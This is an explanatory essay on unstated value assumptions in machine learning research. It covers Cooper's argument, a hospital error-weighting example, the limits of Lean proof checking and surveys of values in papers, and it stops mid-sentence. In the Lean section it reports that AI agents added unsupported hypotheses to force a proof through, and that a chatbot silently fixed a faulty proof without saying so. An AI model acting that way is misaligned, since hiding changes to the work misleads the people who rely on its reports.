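# Normative assumptions in machine learning research and how they can be examined

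## Normative and mathematical assumptions

Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. The theorems, experiments and recommendations in its papers all rest on assumptions. A *mathematical assumption* is a stated formal condition under which a theorem or guarantee holds. A *normative assumption* is a premise about what is good, fair, owed or worth pursuing that a conclusion needs, whether or not anyone states it. Authors usually list their mathematical assumptions before a proof, but they tend to make normative assumptions without listing them when they choose what to measure and what to improve.

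### Basic terms

Suppose a hospital wants a program that examines chest X-rays and flags the patients a doctor should see first. Developers gather old scans and record whether each patient had the disease. This answer is the scan's *label*, and both training and scoring treat it as correct. The scans and labels that developers use to build the program are the *training data*. The program is a *model*, a formula with many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights to make an *objective function* as small as possible. In the simplest case, this function adds up the model's mistakes on the training data, so a lower value means fewer or smaller mistakes.

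A model can do well on scans from its training data by memorizing the answers, so developers set aside some labelled scans as *test data*. *Accuracy* is the share of test cases on which the model's answer matches the label. A *benchmark* is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that many research groups use to evaluate their models.

"Model B agrees with the label on 93% of the test scans" is a descriptive statement about how things are, and anyone with the data can check it by counting. "The hospital should use model B" is a normative statement, and counting can't establish it without a further premise about what the hospital ought to aim for.

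The step from a descriptive claim to a normative one is easy to miss. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, discusses a survey in which Srivastava and colleagues asked people which mathematical definition of fairness best fits their intuitions. They presented the work as descriptive, but also held that the most appropriate definition for a given setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there. Cooper points out that drawing this conclusion from survey answers requires assuming that people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it. The long American dispute over affirmative action, the policy of raising the share of historically marginalised groups among students and employees, is evidence against broad agreement.

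### What a mathematical assumption does

Convexity is the simplest of Cooper's examples. A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t·f(u) + (1 − t)·f(v) for all u and v and every t between 0 and 1. If a point on a convex function is lower than everything near it, it is the lowest point overall. Most training moves downhill in small steps. For convex functions with some limits on how sharply they bend, researchers can prove that this procedure approaches the lowest value, and how fast.

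The proof no longer applies without convexity. For example, f(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w is not convex and has two local minima. Even when carried out correctly, small downhill steps from w = 2 settle near w = 0.96, where f is about 0.29. The lowest point is near w = −1.04, where f is about −0.31.

The analysis of Hogwild!, a method for training one model on several processors at once, assumes that updates are *sparse*, meaning that each one changes only a few weights. This matters because the processors read and change the same list of weights without waiting for each other, so two of them may change the same weight at the same moment. In a model with a million weights, two simultaneous updates overlap about once in 10,000 times if each changes 10 weights at random, but more often than not if each changes 1,000. Cooper notes that when a problem is not sparse enough, it is no longer well defined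 whether Hogwild! gives a correct result.

Batch normalisation rescales the numbers that pass from one layer of a neural network to the next, which speeds up training. Its inventors assumed that these numbers follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and are uncorrelated. They acknowledged that this is false in reality and left the consequences for future work. The false assumption undermined part of their explanation of why batch normalisation works, but the method still worked and became popular.

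Cooper's central claim is that normative assumptions limit where a method applies, just as mathematical ones do. The main example is a proposal by Dutta and colleagues for making a classifier both accurate and fair. They argue that the recorded data describe disadvantaged groups less exactly (a test score, say, is a noisier sign of ability for them), and they prove that collecting more features about the disadvantaged group alone would help that group without changing the results for anyone else. Cooper does not dispute the mathematics, but the recommendation also assumes that collecting data about people is harmless. Data collection is often a form of surveillance, which already falls more heavily on the groups in question. Cooper thinks the extra collection would almost certainly be unfair in mortgage lending but might be tolerable in healthcare. The theorem is the same in both settings,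 but whether its users may act on it differs, so Cooper wants researchers to state and vary normative premises as they do mathematical ones.

Mathematical assumptions, like normative ones, can go unstated in machine learning papers. Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAssumption*, examined 89 published algorithms that make language models run more efficiently, and found that papers often put an assumption into a single sentence or left it in the code. They had a language model rewrite each algorithm as a proof with explicit assumptions, then verified the proofs with Lean, a program that checks them step by step. In one family of these algorithms, a small model drafts text for a large model to check. The new proofs showed that the output of eight published algorithms in this family matches what the large model would have produced alone. The original papers for five of the eight had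 claimed this without proof.

Older mathematics also contains unstated assumptions. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, formalized five classical results of statistics in Lean and traced 32 mathematical conditions to their sources. The sources state 22 of these conditions and presuppose 9, and the remaining one has no identifiable basis in them. Coretto chose the five results as illustrations, so the proportions are weak evidence about statistics in general. Still, mathematicians also rely on tacit assumptions, though they have the advantage of a dependable way to find them.

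### Assumptions as premises of arguments

Machine learning practitioners do not agree on what an assumption is. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) found this in interviews with 22 practitioners. Their paper, *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, takes a definition from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. It uses the philosopher David Hitchcock's account, in which a simple argument consists of one or more reasons (the premises), a target, and an indicator of whether the reasons count for or against the target. The target can be a statement of fact or an instruction such as "use model B".

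On this view, an assumption is a premise that supports the target or fills a gap in the reasoning that leads to it. Mothilal and colleagues add, drawing on the philosopher Robert Ennis, that the target loses some of its support if the premise is false.

This definition makes assumptions easier to find, because an argument does not have to be written down. A developer who drops certain sources from a training dataset does so for some reason, and a colleague can reconstruct that reason later. Mothilal and colleagues also distinguish the premises a person uses from the premises the argument needs. Someone may never have thought about a premise the conclusion depends on, or may believe something the conclusion does not need. Saying that a paper makes a normative assumption is therefore a claim about its argument, and the claim can be true even if the authors never held that value.

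An assumption is therefore always relative to a particular conclusion. In the text-drafting example, the original method drafts a fixed number of words or word-pieces at a time, and a later one varies the number. Sadalski and colleagues mapped which statements depend on which, and found that only the claim about the computing resources used depends on the fixed number. The claim that the output is unchanged holds without it. Similarly, anyone asking which assumptions a benchmark result depends on must first decide which conclusion the result is meant to support.

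### From a higher score to a recommendation

Suppose the test data in the hospital example contain 1,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with the disease. Model A is 91% accurate and model B is 93% accurate, so a developer concludes that the hospital should use B. This conclusion depends on at least the premises below.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | Factual | Later examinations contradict the recorded diagnoses |
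| B's lead is not luck | Factual | The lead disappears on a fresh set of scans |
| Future patients resemble those in the test data | Factual | The hospital has older patients or a different scanner |
| Agreement with the labels captures what the hospital wants from the program | Mixed | The hospital wants earlier treatment, and flagged patients do not get it |
| A missed case and a false alarm are equally bad | Normative | Doctors or patients reject the trade on reflection |
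| Nothing else at stake, such as privacy or cost, outweighs the lead | Mixed | B needs records that patients never agreed to share |
| The hospital ought to use the better model, and not do without one | Normative | Patients have a claim to a doctor's judgment at this stage |

The factual premises are already hard to establish. With 1,000 scans, chance alone typically shifts each score by almost a percentage point, so a two-point lead is only suggestive. The premise about what the score captures is mixed because it combines a question of measurement with a question of purpose. An AI ethicist whom Mothilal and colleagues interviewed raised the measurement question about the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The ethicist said that a language model that does well on the test can produce outputs that resemble good answers to such questions, but that this does not show it can solve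 legal problems.

Even if every factual premise is true, the choice between A and B depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose A misses 10 of the 100 sick patients and raises 80 false alarms, for a total of 90 mistakes, while B misses 40 and raises 30 false alarms, for a total of 70. B is more accurate, but it misses 30 more sick patients. If a missed case counts w times as much as a false alarm, A's weighted total is 10w + 80 and B's is 40w + 30, so B's is lower only when w is below 5/3. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which sets w at 1. A hospital that considers a missed case at least twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer A on the same data.

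### When an assumption fails

When a theorem's condition is false, its proof no longer applies, and its conclusion may be true or false. Coretto's cases contain an example of each. Statistical theory often swaps the order of differentiation and integration "under regularity conditions", a stock phrase that replaces a list of what the swap requires. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, so that its probability density is 1/θ on that interval. The total probability is always 1, so its derivative with respect to θ is 0. Differentiating the density first and then integrating gives −1/θ instead, which is −0.5 when θ = 2. The swap fails because the upper end of the interval moves with θ, so both the condition and the conclusion are false here.

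The other example is estimating the mean and spread of a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. A standard proof that these estimates approach the true values as data accumulate requires the possible values of the mean and spread to lie within a bounded range. The mean of a bell curve can be any number, so that proof does not apply, but statisticians can prove the same conclusion in another way.

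Researchers can check some mathematical conditions directly against data. A programmer can count how many weights each Hogwild! update changes. A single pair of points can refute convexity. In the two-valley function above, the value halfway between the two low points is about 0.98, which is higher than the average of the values at those points, about −0.01. Sampling cannot prove convexity, because an untested pair might violate it.

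It is less obvious what it would mean for a normative assumption to fail, and Cooper's short paper does not say. Such an assumption could fail in at least four ways. It may rest on a false factual belief, as when someone assumes false alarms are harmless and patients then undergo needless biopsies. It may conflict with another aim of the same argument, as Cooper says of a fairness method that puts extra surveillance on the people it is supposed to help. It may have consequences that its own defenders reject once they see them. The hospital's managers, for example, might accept in the abstract that "all errors count the same" but object to leaving 30 more sick patients unflagged to spare 50 healthy ones a false alarm. Finally, the people who bear the consequences, or who have the authority to decide, may reject the assumption itself.

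Normative assumptions therefore play much the same role in an argument as mathematical ones. In both cases, an argument supports its conclusion only as far as its premises hold, and if a premise fails, another argument might still support the conclusion. For example, B might still be the right choice because it costs a tenth as much to run. The comparison is much weaker when it comes to testing assumptions. A counterexample to convexity is a counterexample for every reader, whereas two hospitals can agree on every count in the test data, weigh missed cases differently, and each be consistent. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether one of them could still be mistaken. A proof also fails completely if it lacks one condition, while a doubtful premise may only weaken a practical case for B.

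### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof as code, and Lean checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and describes how AI took over much of the work of formalisation in 2026. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

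Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, for the final check of each proof. "What the kernel certifies is a conditional," Coretto writes, meaning that the conclusion follows if the hypotheses hold. The kernel does not check whether the hypotheses are true of anything, or whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's own manual, the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended.

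A formal statement can differ from the intended theorem in a detail that is easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The version looks right and compiles as a statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would eventually discover this mistake, since nobody could complete a proof.

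*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers how to formalize the textbook sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A faithful version says that there is a single point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every point y. If the quantifiers are swapped, the statement says only that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high, which is trivial because x can be y itself. A proof of the swapped version compiles at once, and later authors may cite it as if it were the real theorem.

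Coretto made a mistake of this sort. One of the five results needed a bound on the probability that a certain condition fails in a problem with p variables. The first version stated that this probability is at most c/p for some constant c. That is true of any probability, since c can equal p, which makes the bound 1. The file compiled with the proof of the bound left for later, and it would also have compiled with a completed proof. Coretto noticed that the statement was nearly empty only by reading it.

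Premises can also accumulate unnoticed. Coretto reports a project by Wei and colleagues in which AI agents, under pressure to finish a proof, added four hypotheses that the source textbook did not support. Lean did not flag them, because a theorem with extra hypotheses is still valid. The researchers found the additions by comparing the hypotheses with the textbook.

A valid formal proof of a correctly stated theorem does not show that the written proof is valid. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true claim about a cubic polynomial with a faulty proof that factored it wrongly, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, so the check confirmed the claim but did not reveal the error in the written argument. Bastounis et al. found similar mismatches in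 OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where some bounds in the Lean code are weaker than those in the paper, though they accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct.

Mathematicians have learned to divide the work, with people vetting the formal statement and software checking the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts in number theory and in Lean had already vetted the short formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several independent checkers verified the proof. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that several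 were used because people had found a run of bugs in the kernel and in other checkers earlier that year.

This worked because number theorists agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means. Formal statements are harder to read when their definitions are longer. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem of algebra, whose statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions that no human is known to have checked carefully. The difficulty in machine learning is different, because formal definitions of words like "fair", "helpful" and "better" may fit on one line, yet people who understand that line perfectly still disagree about whether it captures the idea.

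The hospital's choice would be easy to formalise. A short Lean file could take the four error counts and a weight w as hypotheses and prove which model has the lower weighted total of errors. Model B has the lower total when w = 1, and model A does when w = 5. Both files would compile, so someone would still have to choose w by deciding how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to alarm a healthy one.

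## How rarely papers state their values, and why

Cooper's examples show that particular papers depend on unstated value judgments, but a few examples can't show how common this is. Several groups have tried to find out by counting the values that papers express. A *value* here is a property that people consider desirable in a given kind of thing, such as accuracy in a model. A paper can express a value without stating a normative assumption. For example, an author who writes "our method is 2% more accurate" treats accuracy as desirable but does not say why more accuracy on that dataset is worth having.

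### One hundred influential papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known count. It covers the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Over more than a year, six researchers with backgrounds ranging from robotics to philosophy read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and annotated over 3,500 sentences.

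For each paper, the team recorded how its authors justified the project, which properties they presented as desirable, whether they discussed possible harm, and who employed and funded them. The list of values began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature. The team annotated ten papers together until everyone agreed, and added a new value whenever a sentence praised something not on the list. After combining near-synonyms, they had 59 values.

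| What the papers contain | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance presented as desirable | 96% |
| Generalisation (good results on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |
| No mention of a societal need | 68% |
| A societal need, with no explanation of how the work serves it | 17% |
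| A societal need, with some explanation | 11% |
| A societal need, with a rigorous explanation | 4% |
| No reference to possible negative impact | 98% |

Two papers referred to negative impact, and one of those only mentioned the possibility. None of the others explained the omission, although some were about identifying people in images, swapping faces or synthesising video, and other researchers had already studied the harmful uses of these techniques. Most papers that mentioned a real-world use did so in the introduction and did not return to it.

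Even when papers named a value, they left choices about how to define it unstated. Performance nearly always meant average accuracy, with every case counting equally. Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of that choice in the 100 papers, which also used words like "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy.

### How far the count can be trusted

These figures are out of date, because the newest papers in the sample are from 2019 and NeurIPS first required authors to write about the impact of their work in 2020. NeurIPS later moved the question to a checklist. The copy attached to *ARA* (2026), a paper on assessing whether research can be reproduced, still includes a question about both positive and negative impacts. A NeurIPS paper with this checklist therefore contains some answer about harm, even if only that the question does not apply. The field has also grown,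 from 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

Birhane and colleagues chose the papers for their influence, a method that qualitative researchers call purposive sampling, so the sample was not random even for the years it covered. They argue that highly cited papers shape the field, and that authors who have limited space and need to persuade reviewers reveal what they think the community values. This is a good reason to study such papers, but it doesn't make them typical. Researchers working on any topic can cite a general method, while a paper about one social problem has fewer potential readers, so the sample may overstate how silent the field was. Even if the sample had been random, two papers out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

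Two annotators each worked on 40 of the papers, and they agreed 87.0% of the time about which values a sentence expressed. That sounds high, but most values are absent from most sentences, so even two people marking sentences at random would often agree. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark a value in 10% of sentences. By chance they would agree on 82% of them, so if they agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. Birhane and colleagues used a variant that allows several values per item and got 0.45 for the values in a paper, which they describe as moderate. Agreement was better on how far a paper justified itself by societal need (0.60) and on negative impact (0.79), though the 0.79 depends on very few papers because almost all papers fell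 into the lowest category. The annotators' rankings of the values by how common they were scored 0.80 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. The overall ranking is therefore more reliable than the list of values for any single paper.

Birhane and colleagues' most disputable claim is that papers define these values in ways that centralise power, meaning that they mostly benefit people and organisations that already have a lot of it. Their clearest example is efficiency. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. Papers more often presented efficiency gains as a way to train larger models or use more data, which favours organisations that can afford both.

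This is good evidence about how authors talk about efficiency, but a paper's wording can't show who benefits from it. The study quotes one paper reporting that a new network beat the best existing accuracy with 8.4 times fewer parameters. A company might use that saving to build something bigger, but it might also let a small university lab run a model it couldn't run before. Deciding which effect is larger would take evidence about who later used the methods and what they gained.

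### Larger and later counts

Reading papers by hand takes too long for large samples, so other groups have trained software to do it. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, analysed 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, covering 32 subfields and 86 publication venues. They settled on ten values:

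- performance
- novelty
- efficiency
- generalisability
- openness, which includes reproducibility
- simplicity
- understanding
- integrity, which covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics
- societal implications
- usability

Two team members labelled 1,032 sentences, and the team built word lists to detect each value. They rated the lists by F1, a score that is high only if a list finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. At 0.71, if the two kinds of error are equally common, a list misses 29% of the sentences that express a value, and 29% of the sentences it flags do not express it. The word lists still did better than a prompted language model on at least five of the ten values.

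Abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while those in fields such as human–computer interaction mentioned openness more often. Between 2013 and 2022, seven of the ten values became more common in the abstracts of AI-related subfields. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that AI researchers now state their values more clearly. Researchers may instead have become better at promoting their work, since Jiang and colleagues also count stock phrases such as "propose a technique" as signs of novelty.

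Abstracts are a poor place to look for limitations and harms, because authors use them to present their strongest results and usually discuss limitations and harms in later sections. Jiang and colleagues warn against using their data to draw conclusions about full papers, so the study can't show whether papers mention harms more often than they did in 2019. Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic annotation, and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed subtler ones.

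A third count, *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), uses more of each paper and covers 101,919 papers from the public repository arXiv. A language model extracted each paper's main research question, and a classifier identified the questions that concerned society. Some 12% of papers had such a question, and societal content showed no clear trend between 2014 and 2024. The share was 8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. Even so, the computer science teams wrote 71.2% of all sentences about society in 2024, up from 49.0% in 2014.

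The 12% figure measures what papers are about more than what they assume. For example, Markus and colleagues count a sentence as societal if it says that hate-speech detectors are not yet robust enough for practical use, but their classifier does not record the paper's stance. A paper on detecting tumours could count as societal without saying how bad it is to miss one. The sample also includes the repository's category for computers and society but not its category for machine learning. The figure therefore can't be compared with Birhane and colleagues' figures to show a trend.

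### How practitioners handle assumptions

The interviews by Mothilal and colleagues give some evidence of what people thought about but left out, which counts of published sentences can't show. However, most of the 22 participants build or manage machine learning systems, and only two work in academia. The researchers chose them from 52 volunteers for their experience, so their answers illustrate how assumptions get lost but not how often this happens.

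Some participants thought of assumptions as fixed starting points outside the technical work. One developer said the most basic assumption is that numbers can model human behaviour, because otherwise "there's no work". People rarely examine such an assumption because the whole project depends on it. Others tied assumptions to a particular part of the work, such as the quality of a dataset. These are easier to check, but one scientist said the team lacked time to check everything, so some assumptions became part of the model.

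Participants mostly looked for assumptions after something surprised them. A technical lead described taking parts of the data for granted until a model did better than expected, and only then checking whether information about the answers had leaked into its inputs. This habit is unlikely to expose a normative assumption, because a model that weighs errors in a way patients would reject can still get exactly the scores its developers expect.

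Formal procedures did not always help. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire in which teams had to write a plan for controlling each risk. Colleagues objected that even a horrific system could pass if its developers wrote a plan. In another case, a scientist replaced confidence scores with "high", "medium" and "low" because users read too much into the difference between 0.95 and 0.97. This avoided one misreading but required a new judgment about where to set the cutoffs.

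Written records were also weak. Some participants noted assumptions in change logs, and one admitted forgetting what the notes meant. Those who wrote assumptions down usually listed them without saying which conclusion each one supported. Mothilal and colleagues give an example from the documentation of PaLM 2, a Google language model. It includes a question about whether the developers had prioritised any groups or perspectives when choosing annotators, with the answer "No." If the aim was an inclusive group of annotators, the developers were assuming that hiring without special effort would produce one.

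### Why authors leave values out

Researchers seem to care about the ethics of their work, so indifference probably doesn't explain why their papers rarely state their values. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers in autumn 2019, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the conferences that Birhane and colleagues studied. Of these, 59% agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of potentially harmful work before publishing it, and 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. However, only 17% of the people invited took part, and supporting a practice in a survey takes no effort. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers at North American universities. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences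 of their work, but none did so proactively.

Peer review helps explain why papers rarely state their values. On the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), authors report whether they stated "the full set of assumptions" behind any theoretical results. The closest question about values is whether they discussed potential negative societal impacts. They could answer that question fully without saying why the objective is worth optimising.

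Authors also expect reviewers to penalise candour. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews and surveys with 30 researchers in and around machine learning, over half of whom feared that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One participant left out limitations that might harm society "because societal impacts aren't mentioned in other ML research papers". Another said that reviewers prefer general results, which tempts authors to overstate how general theirs are. In interviews for *Research Borderlands* (Bhatt, August and Antoniak, 2025), nine of ten researchers who publish in several fields said they present a paper's contributions differently for different communities. Counts of stated values therefore partly measure what authors think reviewers will reward.

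Page limits are a weaker explanation. Participants in the study by Smith and colleagues complained about them, but one who could have written two more pages about a dataset's cultural bias decided that this would waste a machine learning audience's time. NeurIPS also exempts its checklist from the page limit, according to the instructions reproduced in *Credal Learning Theory* (2024).

Another proposed explanation is that researchers see their tools as neutral. Birhane et al. observe that few people defend this view in print. The interview evidence for it is mostly second-hand. Two researchers interviewed by Do et al. described colleagues who work on algorithms and leave social questions to others. When talking about themselves, participants more often cited their good intentions. One said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful".

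There is more direct evidence that researchers find impacts hard to predict and feel unqualified to try. Participants told Do and colleagues that they lacked guidelines and training, felt pressure to publish quickly, and could not tell what would go wrong before people used a system. Theorists can argue that their work is too abstract to have foreseeable effects, and *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) does so in its checklist. Yet 18 of the 20 participants could recall unintended consequences of their own work, and one student's adviser had rejected an idea because it could be misused, so some forecasting is possible.

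Unpredictability is also a reason to say little about consequences, but consequences are only part of what papers leave unstated. Researchers can write "we count a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad" without forecasting anything. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees objected that speculative warnings can do harm, and gave the example of untested advice that worried pregnant women for decades. That objection doesn't apply to a statement about how errors are weighted, because such a statement describes a choice the researchers have already made.

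The last explanation is company ties. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of papers in their sample with a corporate author or corporate funding rose from 45% in 2008–09 to 79% in 2018–19. They say this is consistent with the values they found, and cite other scholars who argue that companies actively shape research. But company ties are not necessary for a paper to leave out harm. More than half of the older papers had no such ties, and nearly all of these left it out too, since only two papers in the whole sample referred to harm. Companies could still influence the field indirectly, for instance by affecting which problems become fashionable.

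### Could users supply the values instead?

The best defence of leaving values unstated is that it is a sensible division of labour. Thousands of people may use one algorithm for purposes its inventor never imagined. A hospital knows more than the inventor about what happens to patients after a missed diagnosis, and must answer to them for its decisions. An inventor who built in a judgement about how bad missed diagnoses are would be deciding for people who never asked. On this view a paper should make a conditional claim, as a theorem does, that its method suits anyone who wants to minimise a particular quantity, and users can then decide whether they do.

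The defence works well for some research. If an algorithm takes the relative badness of a missed case, w, as an input, each hospital can set w itself. A proof about what an algorithm can learn may leave every practical choice open.

A paper that reports only an accuracy score can leave out the numbers readers need to apply their own values. Suppose a hospital considers a missed case five times as bad as a false alarm. In 1,000 scans, model A has 10 missed cases and 80 false alarms, for a weighted total of 130. The hospital knows only that model B is 93% accurate, which means 70 errors in 1,000 scans. If these are 40 missed cases and 30 false alarms, B's total is 230, which is worse than A's. If they are 5 missed cases and 65 false alarms, B's total is 90, which is better. The hospital can't tell which model to choose without this breakdown. And if every research group optimises accuracy,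 the model that would suit the hospital best may never be built.

A division of labour also requires someone to do the work that researchers leave to others. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) reports interviews with 25 researchers, nearly all at technology companies. Many believed that their work affects society only through products, but they knew little about how product teams would use it and had little say in that use. They ended up leaving responsibility for its impact to those teams. The practitioners interviewed by Mothilal and colleagues did not reliably take on that responsibility. One lead data scientist treated the safety reports that accompany language models as "terms and conditions" and went straight to the technical documents.

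Universities have similar gaps. Some of the researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues relied on their institution's ethics board to catch harmful consequences. But these boards protect study participants, and the US rule that governs them excludes wider effects on society from their review. One doctoral student assumed that advisers had already thought about the consequences, while several professors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

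These are small interview studies, and none of them followed an assumption from a paper to a working product. They are still evidence against expecting users to fill in whatever authors leave out. For the division of labour to work in the hospital example, the paper's authors would have to report missed cases and false alarms separately, and say that the accuracy score counts them as equally bad.

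## Values in the choice of a learning algorithm

A hospital that receives separate counts of missed cases and false alarms can judge a finished model by its own values. But the hospital still depends on developers' earlier choices about how the program would learn from the scans. A *learning algorithm* is a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a model. Someone might accept that values affect which data people collect and what they use the model for, but still think that the learning in between is only mathematics.

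Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that it isn't. Johnson sets aside prejudice in the data and commercial pressure on engineers, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer who felt no such pressure could build a value-free algorithm. The question covers only algorithms that people use for real decisions. The argument has four steps:

1. A learning algorithm draws conclusions about cases that are not in its data.
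2. Any finite set of data is compatible with many such conclusions.
3. The algorithm therefore needs further assumptions to arrive at one of them.
4. Nobody can choose or justify these assumptions on purely epistemic grounds, meaning by considering only what helps to find the truth.

If this is right, social or ethical values enter all such algorithms, however good the data. Few people dispute that learning needs assumptions beyond the data. They disagree about whether choosing those assumptions requires anything more than a concern for truth.

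### Why data are not enough

Philosophers say that data *underdetermine* a generalisation when the same data are compatible with many others. Suppose three measurements give the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The rule y = x fits them perfectly and predicts y = 4 at x = 4. The rule y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits them just as well and predicts 10. Multiplying the last term by any number k gives another perfect fit, which predicts 4 + 6k. The three measurements are therefore compatible with every possible value of y at x = 4.

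Most people would choose y = x because it is simpler, but the measurements don't show that simpler rules are more often right. Johnson calls assumptions of this kind "canons of inference". Every learning algorithm has some. For example, an algorithm that can only fit straight lines will never return the second rule. Andrews (2025) similarly argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning doesn't let scientists do without theory, because it needs some concepts or theory to get started.

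The *value-free ideal*, the view that only epistemic values (those that serve the search for truth) should influence scientific inference, allows for such assumptions. The usual list of epistemic values comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and consists of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Defenders of the ideal accept that other values affect which topics scientists study, but want to keep those values out of the step from evidence to conclusion. *For Values in Science* (Brown, 2024) reports a near consensus among specialist philosophers that the ideal is untenable, although new defences appear regularly.

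### Whether epistemic values are separate from the rest

Johnson's case for the fourth step draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's list with values from feminist philosophy of science. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, while Longino's includes novelty. If accepted theories have ignored women, a scientist who insists on consistency will tend to preserve the omission, and one who looks for novelty is more likely to challenge it. Johnson infers that people choose between the lists partly according to how satisfied they are with the way things are.

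Engineers face similar choices. They might use a model with a fixed form because it is simple, or one whose form can grow with the data because it is flexible. If someone asks why simplicity matters more than flexibility here, Johnson expects the answer to mention what the program is for and where people will use it, which are partly social matters. An engineer who replies that only epistemic values should count has to justify that claim too, and the justification can be questioned in the same way.

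Johnson also argues that an epistemic value can absorb the values of the society in which people apply it. The example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in how men's and women's bodies process the drug. About twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treated the male body as the standard.

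The example shows that a preference for simplicity can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that simplicity is a social value. The single dose depended on a false factual assumption, that men and women process the drug alike. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would have wanted to know it was false. Social values better explain why the dose took two decades to correct.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

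The *no-free-lunch theorem* is an exact statement of underdetermination in terms of averages. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of it in the 1990s. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with an example about bowls of oatmeal, which can be adapted to medical scans. Suppose a doctor records three yes-or-no features of each scan, giving eight kinds of scan, and the kind determines whether the patient is sick. The training data contain six of the eight kinds. The other two, P and Q, could each indicate sickness or health, so there are four ways to complete the data. The table shows how many of the two unseen kinds each prediction gets right.

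| Prediction | Truth: both sick | Truth: only P sick | Truth: only Q sick | Truth: neither sick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sick | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only P sick | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Only Q sick | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither sick | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Every learning algorithm has to make one of these four predictions. Whatever it predicts for P agrees with two of the completions and disagrees with the other two, and the same is true of Q, so every algorithm averages 50% accuracy.

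This reasoning works for any number of cases. Let X be a finite set of possible inputs, and let f be a function that assigns each input the label 0 or 1. Suppose the training data contain the correct labels for some of the inputs but not all. Then for every learning algorithm A,

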